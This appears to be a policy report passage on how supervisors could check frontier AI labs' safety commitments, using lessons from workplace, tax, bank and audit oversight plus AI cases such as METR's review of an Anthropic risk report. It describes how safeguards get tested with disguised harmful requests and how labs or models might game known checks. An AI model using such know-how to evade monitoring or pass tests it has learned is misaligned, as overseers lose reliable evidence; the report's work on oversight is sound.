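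A more basic objection to using this approach for frontier AI is that the firm in the example breaks the rule two years in three. That may be tolerable for a minor pollutant, but not for a test meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon. With only six companies, a supervisor would also want to watch all of them closely. The approach is more useful for deciding how often to check each promise within one company. If a promise has failed a check, a checker could test it every quarter until it passes twice in a row, and leave minor promises with a clean record to an annual lottery.

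### Evidence that checks change behaviour

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit places that already have problems. A factory is inspected after a serious accident and its injury rate usually falls, but it would probably have fallen anyway after such a bad year. Choosing sites at random removes this difficulty.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that year that annual injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, relative to the comparison group. The improvement appeared to last at least five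 years. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

The study used injury figures from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so a successful inspection can increase the number of recorded injuries. Reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Checks on AI companies' incident reports are likely to have a similar effect, so a rise in reported incidents after a check would not prove that safety got worse.

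The study was not quite a randomised trial because the researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn the workplaces. They had to build the comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason, although it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

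*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) is a later, national study of inspections assigned by lottery. OSHA's local offices entered the number of high-injury workplaces they could inspect, and software picked which ones at random. The study found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. This time the injury figures came from employers, but Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA audited a random sample of the reports against the employers' logs and found little misreporting.

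The lottery also showed that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that an inspection would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries. Past injury records were a poorer guide. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) explains that they do not necessarily show where conditions are worst today or which employers would respond to a visit. This comparison was possible only because the lottery left some workplaces uninspected, so a supervisor that picks only by risk loses the chance to test how well it judges risk.

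Tax offers the clearest evidence on self-reports. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. Third parties, such as employers, report some income to the authority, while other income appears only on the taxpayer's own return. In the version of the paper held by the London School of Economics, the evasion rate was 0.3 per cent for third-party-reported income and 37 per cent for self-reported income. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so on these figures the self-reported 5 per cent accounted for more than four-fifths of the evasion.

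*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the researchers' conclusion that Danes evade little tax mainly because they have few chances to do so. This suggests that supervisors of AI companies should start by checking claims that nobody else can confirm. A cloud provider records how much computing power it sells to a lab, and customers know when a model went on sale, but nobody outside the company may know whether staff read the alerts from an internal monitoring system. AI companies differ from individual taxpayers, and the 37 per cent figure doesn't measure how often labs mislead anyone. But the difference between income that others can confirm and income that only the taxpayer reports is so large that some version of it probably exists elsewhere.

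The Danish experiment also tested deterrence directly. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and more so when they stated a higher chance of an audit. People who had already been audited also reported substantially more. A supervisor may therefore gain by announcing how likely a check is without revealing which items it will check.

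The best evidence on how often to check comes from American banks. The law requires an examination at least every 12 months, but healthy, well-run banks below a certain size may wait up to 18 months. The threshold was $250 million in assets for most of the period studied and rose to $500 million in the mid-2000s. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) compared healthy banks on either side of the threshold between 1994 and 2012. Banks just below it went about 98 days longer between examinations but were otherwise much like those just above. Because the threshold moved, the study could also subtract any other differences that always existed between banks of those sizes.

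Examining a bank 100 days sooner reduced its share of bad loans by 0.64 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 1 per cent. It also raised return on equity by 1.68 points, compared with an average of about 12 per cent. Three years after the examinations, the effect on return on equity had disappeared, but the share of bad loans was still 0.43 points lower. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because a fall of more than half in bad loans is surprisingly large and the figures come from the banks' own reports. A simple comparison of banks by examination frequency showed almost no benefit, probably because examiners visit weak banks more often.

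Rezende and Wu warn that their results may not apply to very large banks, and frontier labs differ even more from small local banks. Still, every bank in the comparison had a good rating, so the study gives a reason to avoid long gaps between checks even for firms with good records.

### Signals that should trigger a check

A supervisor also needs to react when something happens between planned checks. Employees often know about a problem before anyone else does, but a supervisor can act on it only after hearing about it. For example, OpenAI's staff reportedly raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face breach.

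Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the staff member from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public.

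These are useful protections, but the policy does not guarantee that any report will reach an outside supervisor. The channel is also narrow. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that an earlier published version covered only breaches of the scaling policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An outside checker could ask for the full register of reports and compare it with the quarterly updates. The checker should also read some of the reports that Anthropic rejected, because the company decides which ones count as substantiated.

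Incidents can also trigger checks. About half of American workplace inspections follow complaints or accidents, according to Levine. When a company discloses an incident, the checker should examine the control that failed, both there and at the other companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents during testing, which would justify checking test environments at all six signatories of the White House accord, including those that have reported nothing.

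Supervisors should also question unusual data, even when it shows improvement. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent in one year. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds that chance explains the overall fall at 1 in 14,000, and reports that continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent.

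The auditors may have improved a great deal. The author suspects, however, that someone removed findings before publication, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The rate could also have fallen without any change in the auditors' work if inspectors had picked fewer risky audits. The bank's failure rate similarly differed between samples, at 30 per cent in one and about 5 per cent in the other. A supervisor that publishes a failure rate should therefore publish separate figures for its risk-based and random selections.

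Missing information can be the easiest warning sign to overlook. Some employers never send OSHA their injury figures. If OSHA inspected only employers that reported high injury rates, others could avoid inspection by not reporting, so it also inspects a random sample of those that don't report. For an AI lab, the missing information might be a Risk Report that does not appear within six months, test results that are not published for a new model, or a staff reporting channel that has received nothing all year. None of these proves a breach. An empty channel may mean that there are no problems to report or that employees don't trust it, and a few confidential interviews would help to tell which.

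### Choosing among claims, models and dates

There are about half a dozen frontier AI companies, so a supervisor can check each one every year, as the PCAOB does with the largest audit firms. The supervisor would then choose at random what to check within each company.

| What to select | Choose for risk | Draw at random |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Promises that guard against the worst harms and that nobody outside can confirm | A few from the rest of the list |
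| Models | The most capable new model, and any internal model that does research with little supervision | One from a full list of released and internal models |
| Dates | The weeks before a launch, when staff are under most pressure | Several days from the past year, drawn after the year has ended |

Suppose a company has made fifty claims and a team can check twelve a year. If the team picks all twelve by risk and the company can guess which they will be, the other 38 have no chance of being checked, and no penalty is large enough to deter the company from breaching them. If the team instead picks eight by risk and draws four at random from the remaining 42, each of those 42 has about a 9.5 per cent chance of being checked. Assuming again that a check detects half of all breaches, deterring a breach that saves the company $10 million would then take a penalty above $210 million. For the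 eight claims that the team always checks, anything above $20 million would be enough. The claims that would be most dangerous to breach should therefore be among those eight, with the random draw as a weaker safeguard for the rest.

The choice of dates matters because many promises apply continuously. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A checker who looks only at the date the report covers will see the company when it is best prepared. If a monitoring system was off for 30 days in the year, checking one random day would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding the gap, while checking ten different random days would have a 58 per cent chance. This works only if the company keeps daily logs, so the checker has to ask for them before the year begins.

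The company should hand over its complete list of models before the checker draws from it, since a company that knew the result could leave a model off. The checker can then number the list and choose with dice or a published lottery result, so that both sides can confirm later that nobody influenced the choice. If a credible staff report or similar evidence calls for another check, the checker should add it and keep the random ones. Otherwise, in a year with many such reports, the extra checks would replace the random ones, and the company could again predict which of its promises nobody would test.

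## Thematic reviews: one question put to many firms

Once a supervisor has picked a promise to check, it can use a thematic review to learn what is normal across firms. If a bank takes nine days to tell its board about a security breach, the supervisor can judge whether that is slow only by comparing the bank with others.

The FCA uses thematic reviews to assess current or emerging risks in a sector, and uses some simply to learn what is happening. The results go out of date, and the FCA now treats most of its reviews from before 2022 as historical.

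### How a review runs

According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Thematic reviews*, a dedicated team conducts these reviews through desk analysis, site visits and interviews. In one review, the Reserve Bank and the country's Financial Markets Authority examined whether the boards of banks, insurers, deposit takers and investment managers had the foundations of good governance.

The two authorities assessed all the firms against a standard that none of the firms had written. It consisted of the law, the conditions in firms' licences and the authorities' own guidance. Where the authorities had no guidance on a point, they looked at what other local and foreign bodies recommended.

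The Reserve Bank of New Zealand and its partner chose 29 firms and collected their board policies, procedures and records. A common template makes this stage easier, especially if it asks for specific facts. If a supervisor asks each firm for the date of each serious breach last year and the date the board heard about it, it can compare the answers in a single table. Open questions such as "How does your board oversee risk?" produce long written answers that are harder to compare.

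Suppose 25 boards heard about breaches within two weeks, three heard after more than two months, and one firm recorded no breaches. The supervisor should interview the four unusual firms, and also one or two of the 25, because the typical firms may all be making the same mistake. The New Zealand authorities had time to interview board members and executives at every firm in the sample.

Dutch supervisors show each firm their preliminary findings and let it respond before they reach a conclusion, according to Projective Group's *DNB investigates compliance with laws and regulations* (2022), a consultancy's guide for Dutch firms. This is useful because a response can correct a misleading comparison. For example, a firm that looks slow may have counted from the day of the breach, while the others counted from the day they discovered it.

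Supervisors then gave each New Zealand firm detailed feedback in private and worked with it on a plan to fix the problems. The authorities kept the names of the 29 firms confidential. Their public report described good practice and areas for improvement, and they encouraged the boards of other firms to assess themselves against it and discuss the result. This spreads the lessons with little extra work for supervisors, but it also produces new self-reports that nobody has checked.

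### When the supervisor supplies the test data

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), compared firms by testing their systems rather than relying on their descriptions. Financial firms must screen customers and payments against lists of people and organisations under sanctions. In an examination that DNB (2023) describes, 31 banks and payment institutions ran their own screening systems on lists of names that an outside party had compiled.

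Two-thirds of the institutions performed satisfactorily, meaning their systems could detect most sanctioned names and transactions. The other third missed too many, and DNB told them to fix the problem. In its more detailed feedback, DNB called the systems highly effective overall, so a supervisor who looked only at the average would have had little reason to worry.

Some systems did not include the Dutch national terrorism list. Several institutions also struggled to detect names that the testers had altered. Screening software has a "fuzzy matching" setting, which determines how similar a name must be to a listed one before the software raises an alert. A strict setting might catch "Petrov" but miss "Petroff", while a loose one would also flag many innocent customers. Some institutions did not know what their setting was, or that the supplier could change it for them.

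Many institutions trusted software from an outside supplier and never ran their own spot checks. Their compliance managers could have attested in good faith that the screening worked, and a review of their written procedures might have found nothing wrong.

DNB tested efficiency as well as effectiveness. Detection alone would be a poor measure, because software that flagged every customer would catch every sanctioned one. But the institutions knew about the test and ran the names themselves, so an institution could have tightened its settings beforehand. The results also provide little information about what staff do after an alert.

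DNB repeated the exercise in 2025 with 21 banks, 20 trust offices (which manage companies on behalf of clients), 10 insurers and 8 payment institutions. DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) reports that 15 of the 59 had to make repairs. The share fell from a third to a quarter, but the samples differ too much for a direct comparison. DNB found a clear improvement among banks and payment institutions. Institutions were also testing their systems more often and talking to their suppliers about the settings. The first test probably helped, though sanctions on Russia had given every bank another reason to improve its screening.

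### Australia's 36 self-assessments

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, did nearly the opposite and let firms examine themselves however they liked. In May 2018 it published the results of an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, which had been through a series of scandals. The inquiry found that years of financial success had made the bank less alert to risks, especially those such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. It described the bank as complacent, with staff too collegial to challenge one another.

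APRA wanted to know whether other firms had the same problems, so it wrote to the chairs of 36 institutions: nine banks and other deposit takers, 16 insurers and 11 pension funds. Each board had to endorse a written assessment of its own firm's governance, accountability and culture. APRA had received all 36 assessments by mid-December.

APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) explains that APRA let boards choose their own method because the choice would indicate how seriously each board took the task. But APRA announced that it would look for evidence from every level of the firm, a challenge to the findings from someone outside the risk department, and insights that the board could use.

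Most institutions examined themselves critically. Some copied the inquiry's methods, with case studies, interviews and staff surveys, and many hired consultants to challenge the findings. A small number treated the exercise as a formality and argued that Commonwealth Bank's problems could not arise in a business of their size or type. APRA's text does not give the number, but Guerdon Associates' *APRA’s findings on boards’ self-assessment of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) puts it at six to eight of the 36.

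When APRA compared the assessments, it found that many boards admitted weaknesses in most or all of the areas the inquiry had covered, yet described their firms as well governed, with strong executives and a board that challenged them appropriately. One such firm might have been right about its board, but because so many gave the same account, APRA suspected that boards and senior managers had a blind spot about their own effectiveness.

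Boards and executives already knew about most of the problems the assessments described, and some had let them persist for years because of other work or a shortage of money. Although the firms listed many planned repairs, APRA thought they had often described symptoms without finding the causes. Evidence on culture was particularly thin, with many firms relying on a few questions in a general staff survey. The exercise was therefore more effective at getting boards to acknowledge known problems in writing than at finding new ones.

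In July 2019, APRA (2019) responded to those admissions by raising the minimum capital of three large banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank (NAB) and Westpac, by A$500 million each. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. In August, APRA raised the requirement for the insurer Allianz by A$250 million. Commonwealth Bank already had to hold an extra A$1 billion because of the inquiry.

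APRA justified the four new requirements by pointing to gaps the firms had identified in themselves. This gives boards an incentive to find fewer faults next time, since they may hope to hold less capital as a result. APRA tried to counter this by also asking whether boards had been self-critical enough, and by adjusting its supervision of each firm to the quality of the firm's assessment. A supervisor of AI labs would need a similar rule. It should set a deadline for fixing any weak safeguard a lab reports, and inspect a lab more closely if it reports no weaknesses.

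Westpac's later history shows that a good self-assessment guarantees little. The bank made 45 recommendations to itself in 2018. A year later, Australia's financial crime agency accused it of failing to report a large number of international transfers. APRA doubled the extra capital it required Westpac to hold to A$1 billion and ordered the bank to reassess its repair plan. In May 2020 Westpac announced that it had implemented 30 of the recommendations "from a design standpoint". The reassessment, which Westpac (2020) published that July, drew on about 500 documents and discussions with about 50 employees, and concluded that important aspects of the bank's risk culture were still immature and reactive.

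So two-thirds of the recommendations were recorded as complete, while the bank's habits had changed much less. In December 2020, APRA concluded that Westpac had failed to deliver the improvements after almost two years of work (APRA, 2020), and the bank signed a court-enforceable undertaking. APRA removed half of the extra capital requirement in 2024 and the rest in October 2025 (APRA, 2025).

In 2019 APRA gave ANZ, NAB and Westpac the same extra capital requirement, A$500 million each. APRA (2022) lifted the last of Commonwealth Bank's extra requirement, and APRA (2024) lifted NAB's. ANZ's rose to A$750 million in 2024 and to A$1 billion in April 2025, when APRA (2025) found that weaknesses remained across the bank more than six years after its self-assessment.

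Comparing documents can therefore identify firms that made little effort and weaknesses that most firms share, but it is a poor way to predict which firms will carry out their plans. Its influence may also be brief. In a European Central Bank comparison of desk reviews with on-site inspections, the effect of the desk reviews faded within two quarters.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the closest equivalent to a thematic review of AI labs. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and it has no power to require anything of the companies.

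The institute's staff gathered public material up to 3 June 2026, including company reports, research papers, test results and journalism. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers and what financial ties they have to outside evaluators. Five of the nine companies replied. The staff arranged the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded companies in the areas they knew and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

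| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
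| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The Index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in one passage and C in its table. The C is probably right, because a C+ corresponds to 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are also more open, or perhaps their answers gave reviewers more to reward. Companies also get credit for answering under one indicator, which could alone account for Z.ai's lead of a hundredth of a point over Alibaba Cloud.

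The gaps the companies share are more informative than small differences in rank. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the Index assessed. In such a trial, some volunteers attempt a task related to a dangerous one with the model's help and others without it, to measure how much the model improves their performance. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Five had published safety frameworks, but their thresholds were rarely numerical, so an outsider could seldom tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

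The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because it cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret, and it did not try to assess what companies spend on protecting model weights. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies, but outsiders can notice such a mismatch only when a dispute becomes public.

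The grading is also open to doubt, partly because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported how often their two scorers gave the same answer about the 2023 White House commitments. In addition, one of the Index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still run excellent safety tests.

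### When each lab sets its own terms

A supervisor with full access to the labs would still lack a yardstick like the one the New Zealand authorities had. Each lab sets its own thresholds and tests, so two labs can both report that a model is "below the threshold" and mean different things.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test doesn't show whether the model could have answered. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, which could overstate the model's abilities but makes the test less likely to miss one.

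How a lab counts refusals can change whether it judges a model dangerous. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about dangerous biology, answers 40 correctly, answers 30 wrongly and refuses 30. A lab that counts refusals as successes would report 70 per cent, one that counts them as failures would report 40 per cent, and one that leaves them out would report 57 per cent. If each lab's threshold were 50 per cent, the first and third would judge the model dangerous and the second would not.

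Better science cannot settle every choice of this kind. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that all of these decisions may be defensible, but objects that companies can present them as technical details, or not explain them at all, so nobody outside can challenge them.

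The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where a company has to make a judgement call. For each one, the company would state what it decided and on what principle, but it would remain free to decide as it liked. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to add the taxonomy to the next revision of the AI Act's code of practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from companies, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but under the code companies still largely decide which choices to explain. With a common list, the Office could see where labs agree and which lab keeps making unusual choices.

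The taxonomy would make the labs' answers easier to compare, but not their scores. A supervisor who knows that one lab counted refusals as successes and another as failures still can't tell which model is more dangerous. To do that, the supervisor needs the number of correct, wrong and refused answers from each lab to recalculate every score by the same rule. Companies might also fill in the list with stock phrases. A supervisor could discourage this by asking for the record of a decision, such as the memo that proposed it, along with the explanation.

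### A review of one question at five labs

Suppose the AI Office wants to know how each company decides that a safeguard is good enough. That question is too broad to produce comparable answers, so the Office narrows it to the safeguards that stop a company's most capable public model from helping with biological weapons. It sends the same template to the five companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

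| Request | What a comparison might reveal |
|---|---|
| The standard that the safeguard had to meet, with the date when the lab adopted it | A lab that set its standard after seeing the results |
| The hours that testers spent trying to defeat the safeguard, and who paid them | A lab that allowed 40 hours where the others allowed 500 |
| The number of harmful requests blocked and let through, and of harmless requests blocked by mistake | Scores that look alike only because the labs count differently |
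| Every safeguard that the lab rejected or sent back for more work in the past year | A lab that has never rejected one |
| The name of the person who approved the release, and any written objections | Approval by someone whose bonus depends on the launch date |

The Office could then use the Dutch method. Biologists would write 200 harmful requests in plain language, disguise each one by translating it or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and add 100 harmless questions that a biology student might ask. If one lab's safeguards blocked 198 of the plain requests and 190 of the disguised ones, while another's blocked 199 plain and 120 disguised, the Office would have found a difference that it could not have learned from either lab's framework.

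The Office should send the requests itself, from ordinary customer accounts, because a lab that knew about the test could temporarily tighten its safeguards. It should also keep the requests secret, because a lab could train its model to refuse those particular requests. Some labs may notice the accounts and close them, which would be evidence that their monitoring works.

Results from five labs are harder to interpret than results from 36 firms, where a firm that behaves oddly stands out. Five labs may split three to two, and all five may be wrong. The Office would therefore need its own minimum standard, such as blocking 95 per cent of the disguised requests, and should set it before seeing any results. Anonymity would not work well, because readers could probably guess which lab a description fitted. It would be simpler to publish each lab's score under its name and keep the successful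 disguises private.

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no published frameworks, but the Office could invite them to complete the same template. The answers from the five labs in the review would also help the Office decide where to look next. For example, if one lab's records showed that an executive had approved a safeguard before the testers had finished, the Office would need to see that lab's internal messages from the week of the decision.

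## Follow-up deep dives: one issue at one firm

A thematic review may suggest that an executive at one lab approved a safeguard before the testers had finished. The executive may have ignored the tests, or the date on a form may be wrong. The supervisor can use a deep dive to find out what happened, but it takes far more resources per firm than a thematic review, so the supervisor needs a good reason to start one.

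A supervisor might start a follow-up deep dive because of an unusual answer in a thematic review, two records that contradict each other, a string of small breaches that the firm keeps correcting, or an important claim that depends on a single piece of evidence.

### How a deep dive runs

Suppose the lab's approval form is dated 3 March and the final test log 9 March. The supervisor should ask what test results the executive had on 3 March and whether they met the standard the lab had set. Whether the lab takes testing seriously would be too broad a question for a deep dive.

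The supervisor then asks for the records behind the claim: the approval form, the time-stamped test logs, the results as they stood on 3 March and the messages between the executive and the testers that week. The supervisor should also tell the lab to stop deleting any of these, because many companies erase old messages automatically. A memo written afterwards to explain the decision is weaker evidence, since its author knew what the supervisor was looking for.

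The review team needs at least one person who understands the tests well enough to notice that half the questions are missing from a log, and another who can interview the executive and the testers separately and compare their accounts.

Next, the reviewers show the lab a draft. The lab might reply that the 9 March log records a repeat of the test, and that the original test ended on 1 March. The reviewers should ask for the raw output of the original test before changing the draft, and keep a list of every change they make at the lab's request.

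Reviewers can conclude that the evidence supports the firm's claim, contradicts it, or is too limited to settle the matter. Firms tend to present the third conclusion as if it cleared them.

### Britain's skilled person reviews

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and insurers, can order a deep dive under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. An outside expert, legally called a "skilled person", investigates the questions the regulator has set. Most of these experts work for accountancy firms, law firms or specialist consultancies.

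The regulator can tell the firm to hire an expert whom the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013 it has also been able to hire the expert itself. The firm pays in both cases, which raises questions about independence. However, the regulator decides what the expert must examine and receives the full report, which it rarely publishes.

The firm has a legal duty to help the skilled person, and so does anyone who has provided the firm with services related to the matter. For example, if a bank has outsourced its customer checks, the contractor can't refuse to help on the grounds that its only client is the bank.

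The FCA orders a few dozen of these reviews in a typical year, and each costs from tens of thousands of pounds to several million. At 50 a year, about one in 700 of the firms it supervises would face one. A supervisor of six AI companies could use such a power on each company much more often, and the companies could easily afford the bill.

### Wirecard: ask whoever holds the money

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for it. The proceeds supposedly sat in bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard.

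Wirecard's auditor, EY, approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* later reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, and had not confirmed the balances directly with the bank in Singapore.

In October 2019 the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accountancy firm, KPMG, to carry out a special audit of the allegations. KPMG wanted proof that did not come from Wirecard, including bank records for about €1 billion in the trustee's accounts and transaction data from the partners. The trustee and several of the partners did not cooperate.

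Days before KPMG's report came out on 28 April 2020, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. KPMG had indeed found no proof of fraud, but it also could not confirm that the balances existed or that the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 was genuine.

By then Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in two banks in the Philippines. In June, both banks said the documents showing the balances were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

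A checker should get evidence from whoever holds it, through a channel that the firm does not control. If a lab says that outside testers spent 500 hours attacking a safeguard, the checker should ask the testers for their time sheets, using contact details that did not come from the lab. If the evidence does not arrive by a fixed date, the checker should record its absence as a finding.

The checker also needs enough people. In February 2019 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, asked the private body that then enforced accounting rules to examine Wirecard's books. That body assigned essentially one employee to the case and had not finished the examination when Wirecard collapsed.

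### London Capital & Finance: put the warnings together

At Wirecard somebody eventually asked the right question, but London Capital & Finance (LCF) collapsed in January 2019 before the FCA had asked it. LCF had raised about £237 million from some 11,600 people by selling "mini-bonds" (loans from the public to a company) and had lent most of the money to a small group of connected borrowers.

The FCA had authorised LCF, but issuing the bonds was not a regulated activity. LCF mentioned its authorisation in its advertising, and many investors took this to mean that the bonds were safe.

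Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, investigated the FCA's handling of LCF and concluded in a December 2020 report that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. A financial adviser had written to the FCA about LCF in 2015. Members of the public had phoned to report suspected fraud, and some call handlers had reassured them that LCF was authorised. The team that polices advertising had repeatedly told LCF to correct misleading promotions and closed each case once LCF made the change. Staff who saw the firm's financial information had not learned to recognise signs of fraud in it.

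Each team dealt with its own part and often decided that the rest was outside its remit. A single reviewer with the letter, the call notes and the list of corrected advertisements would have had good reason to ask where the investors' money was going. The FCA did not order LCF to withdraw its marketing until December 2018, about seven weeks before the firm collapsed.

One person should see every warning about a firm, wherever it arrives, and write down whether it calls for a deep dive and why. Setting a trigger in advance also helps. For example, a third corrected breach of the same kind within a year could automatically open a deep dive.

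Signs of trouble at AI labs can likewise end up in separate places, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, CAISI, the EU's AI Office, the labs' own reporting channels and the press, and nobody is responsible for putting them together.

### METR and the survey of 16 employees

METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is the closest that frontier AI has come to a documented deep dive. The most instructive, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined one argument in the February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

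The argument had three steps. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It was therefore far from automating AI research. Since Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, the model was not about to automate those either. The first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic had previously used.

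The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic summarized the result in its report as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Five of the 16 had first answered differently. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* had pointed to figures that Anthropic published in the model's system card, a document that describes a model and its tests. Three employees had said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

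At that stage, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after the follow-up. During the second review, it learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the person still had not answered "no" to the question Anthropic meant.

METR proposed an accurate version, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 said, after follow-up, that the chance was below 50 per cent. METR prepared one review of the report as it stood and another on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the original to readers. This is a good way to handle a firm's corrections, because readers can see what the firm said before anyone challenged it.

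The answer options were too coarse to show that the risk was very low. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. Suppose two people misread the question and ticked "likely" when they meant "unlikely", while two others made the opposite mistake. Following up with only the first two corrects their answers but not the others', so the survey makes the model look weaker than the staff believe it is. Anthropic could have avoided this by asking all 16 the same follow-up question.

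The survey's wording pushed in the same direction. Employees read in the first sentence that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a safety level with stricter requirements. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had actually made them 19 per cent slower.

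Anthropic's argument also did not cover the possibility that research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, and even a perfect survey would not have fixed this. This could happen if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR graded the report's evidence and conclusion separately. It agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR was persuaded by its own testing of Opus 4.6 and by the public's months of using the model without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science.

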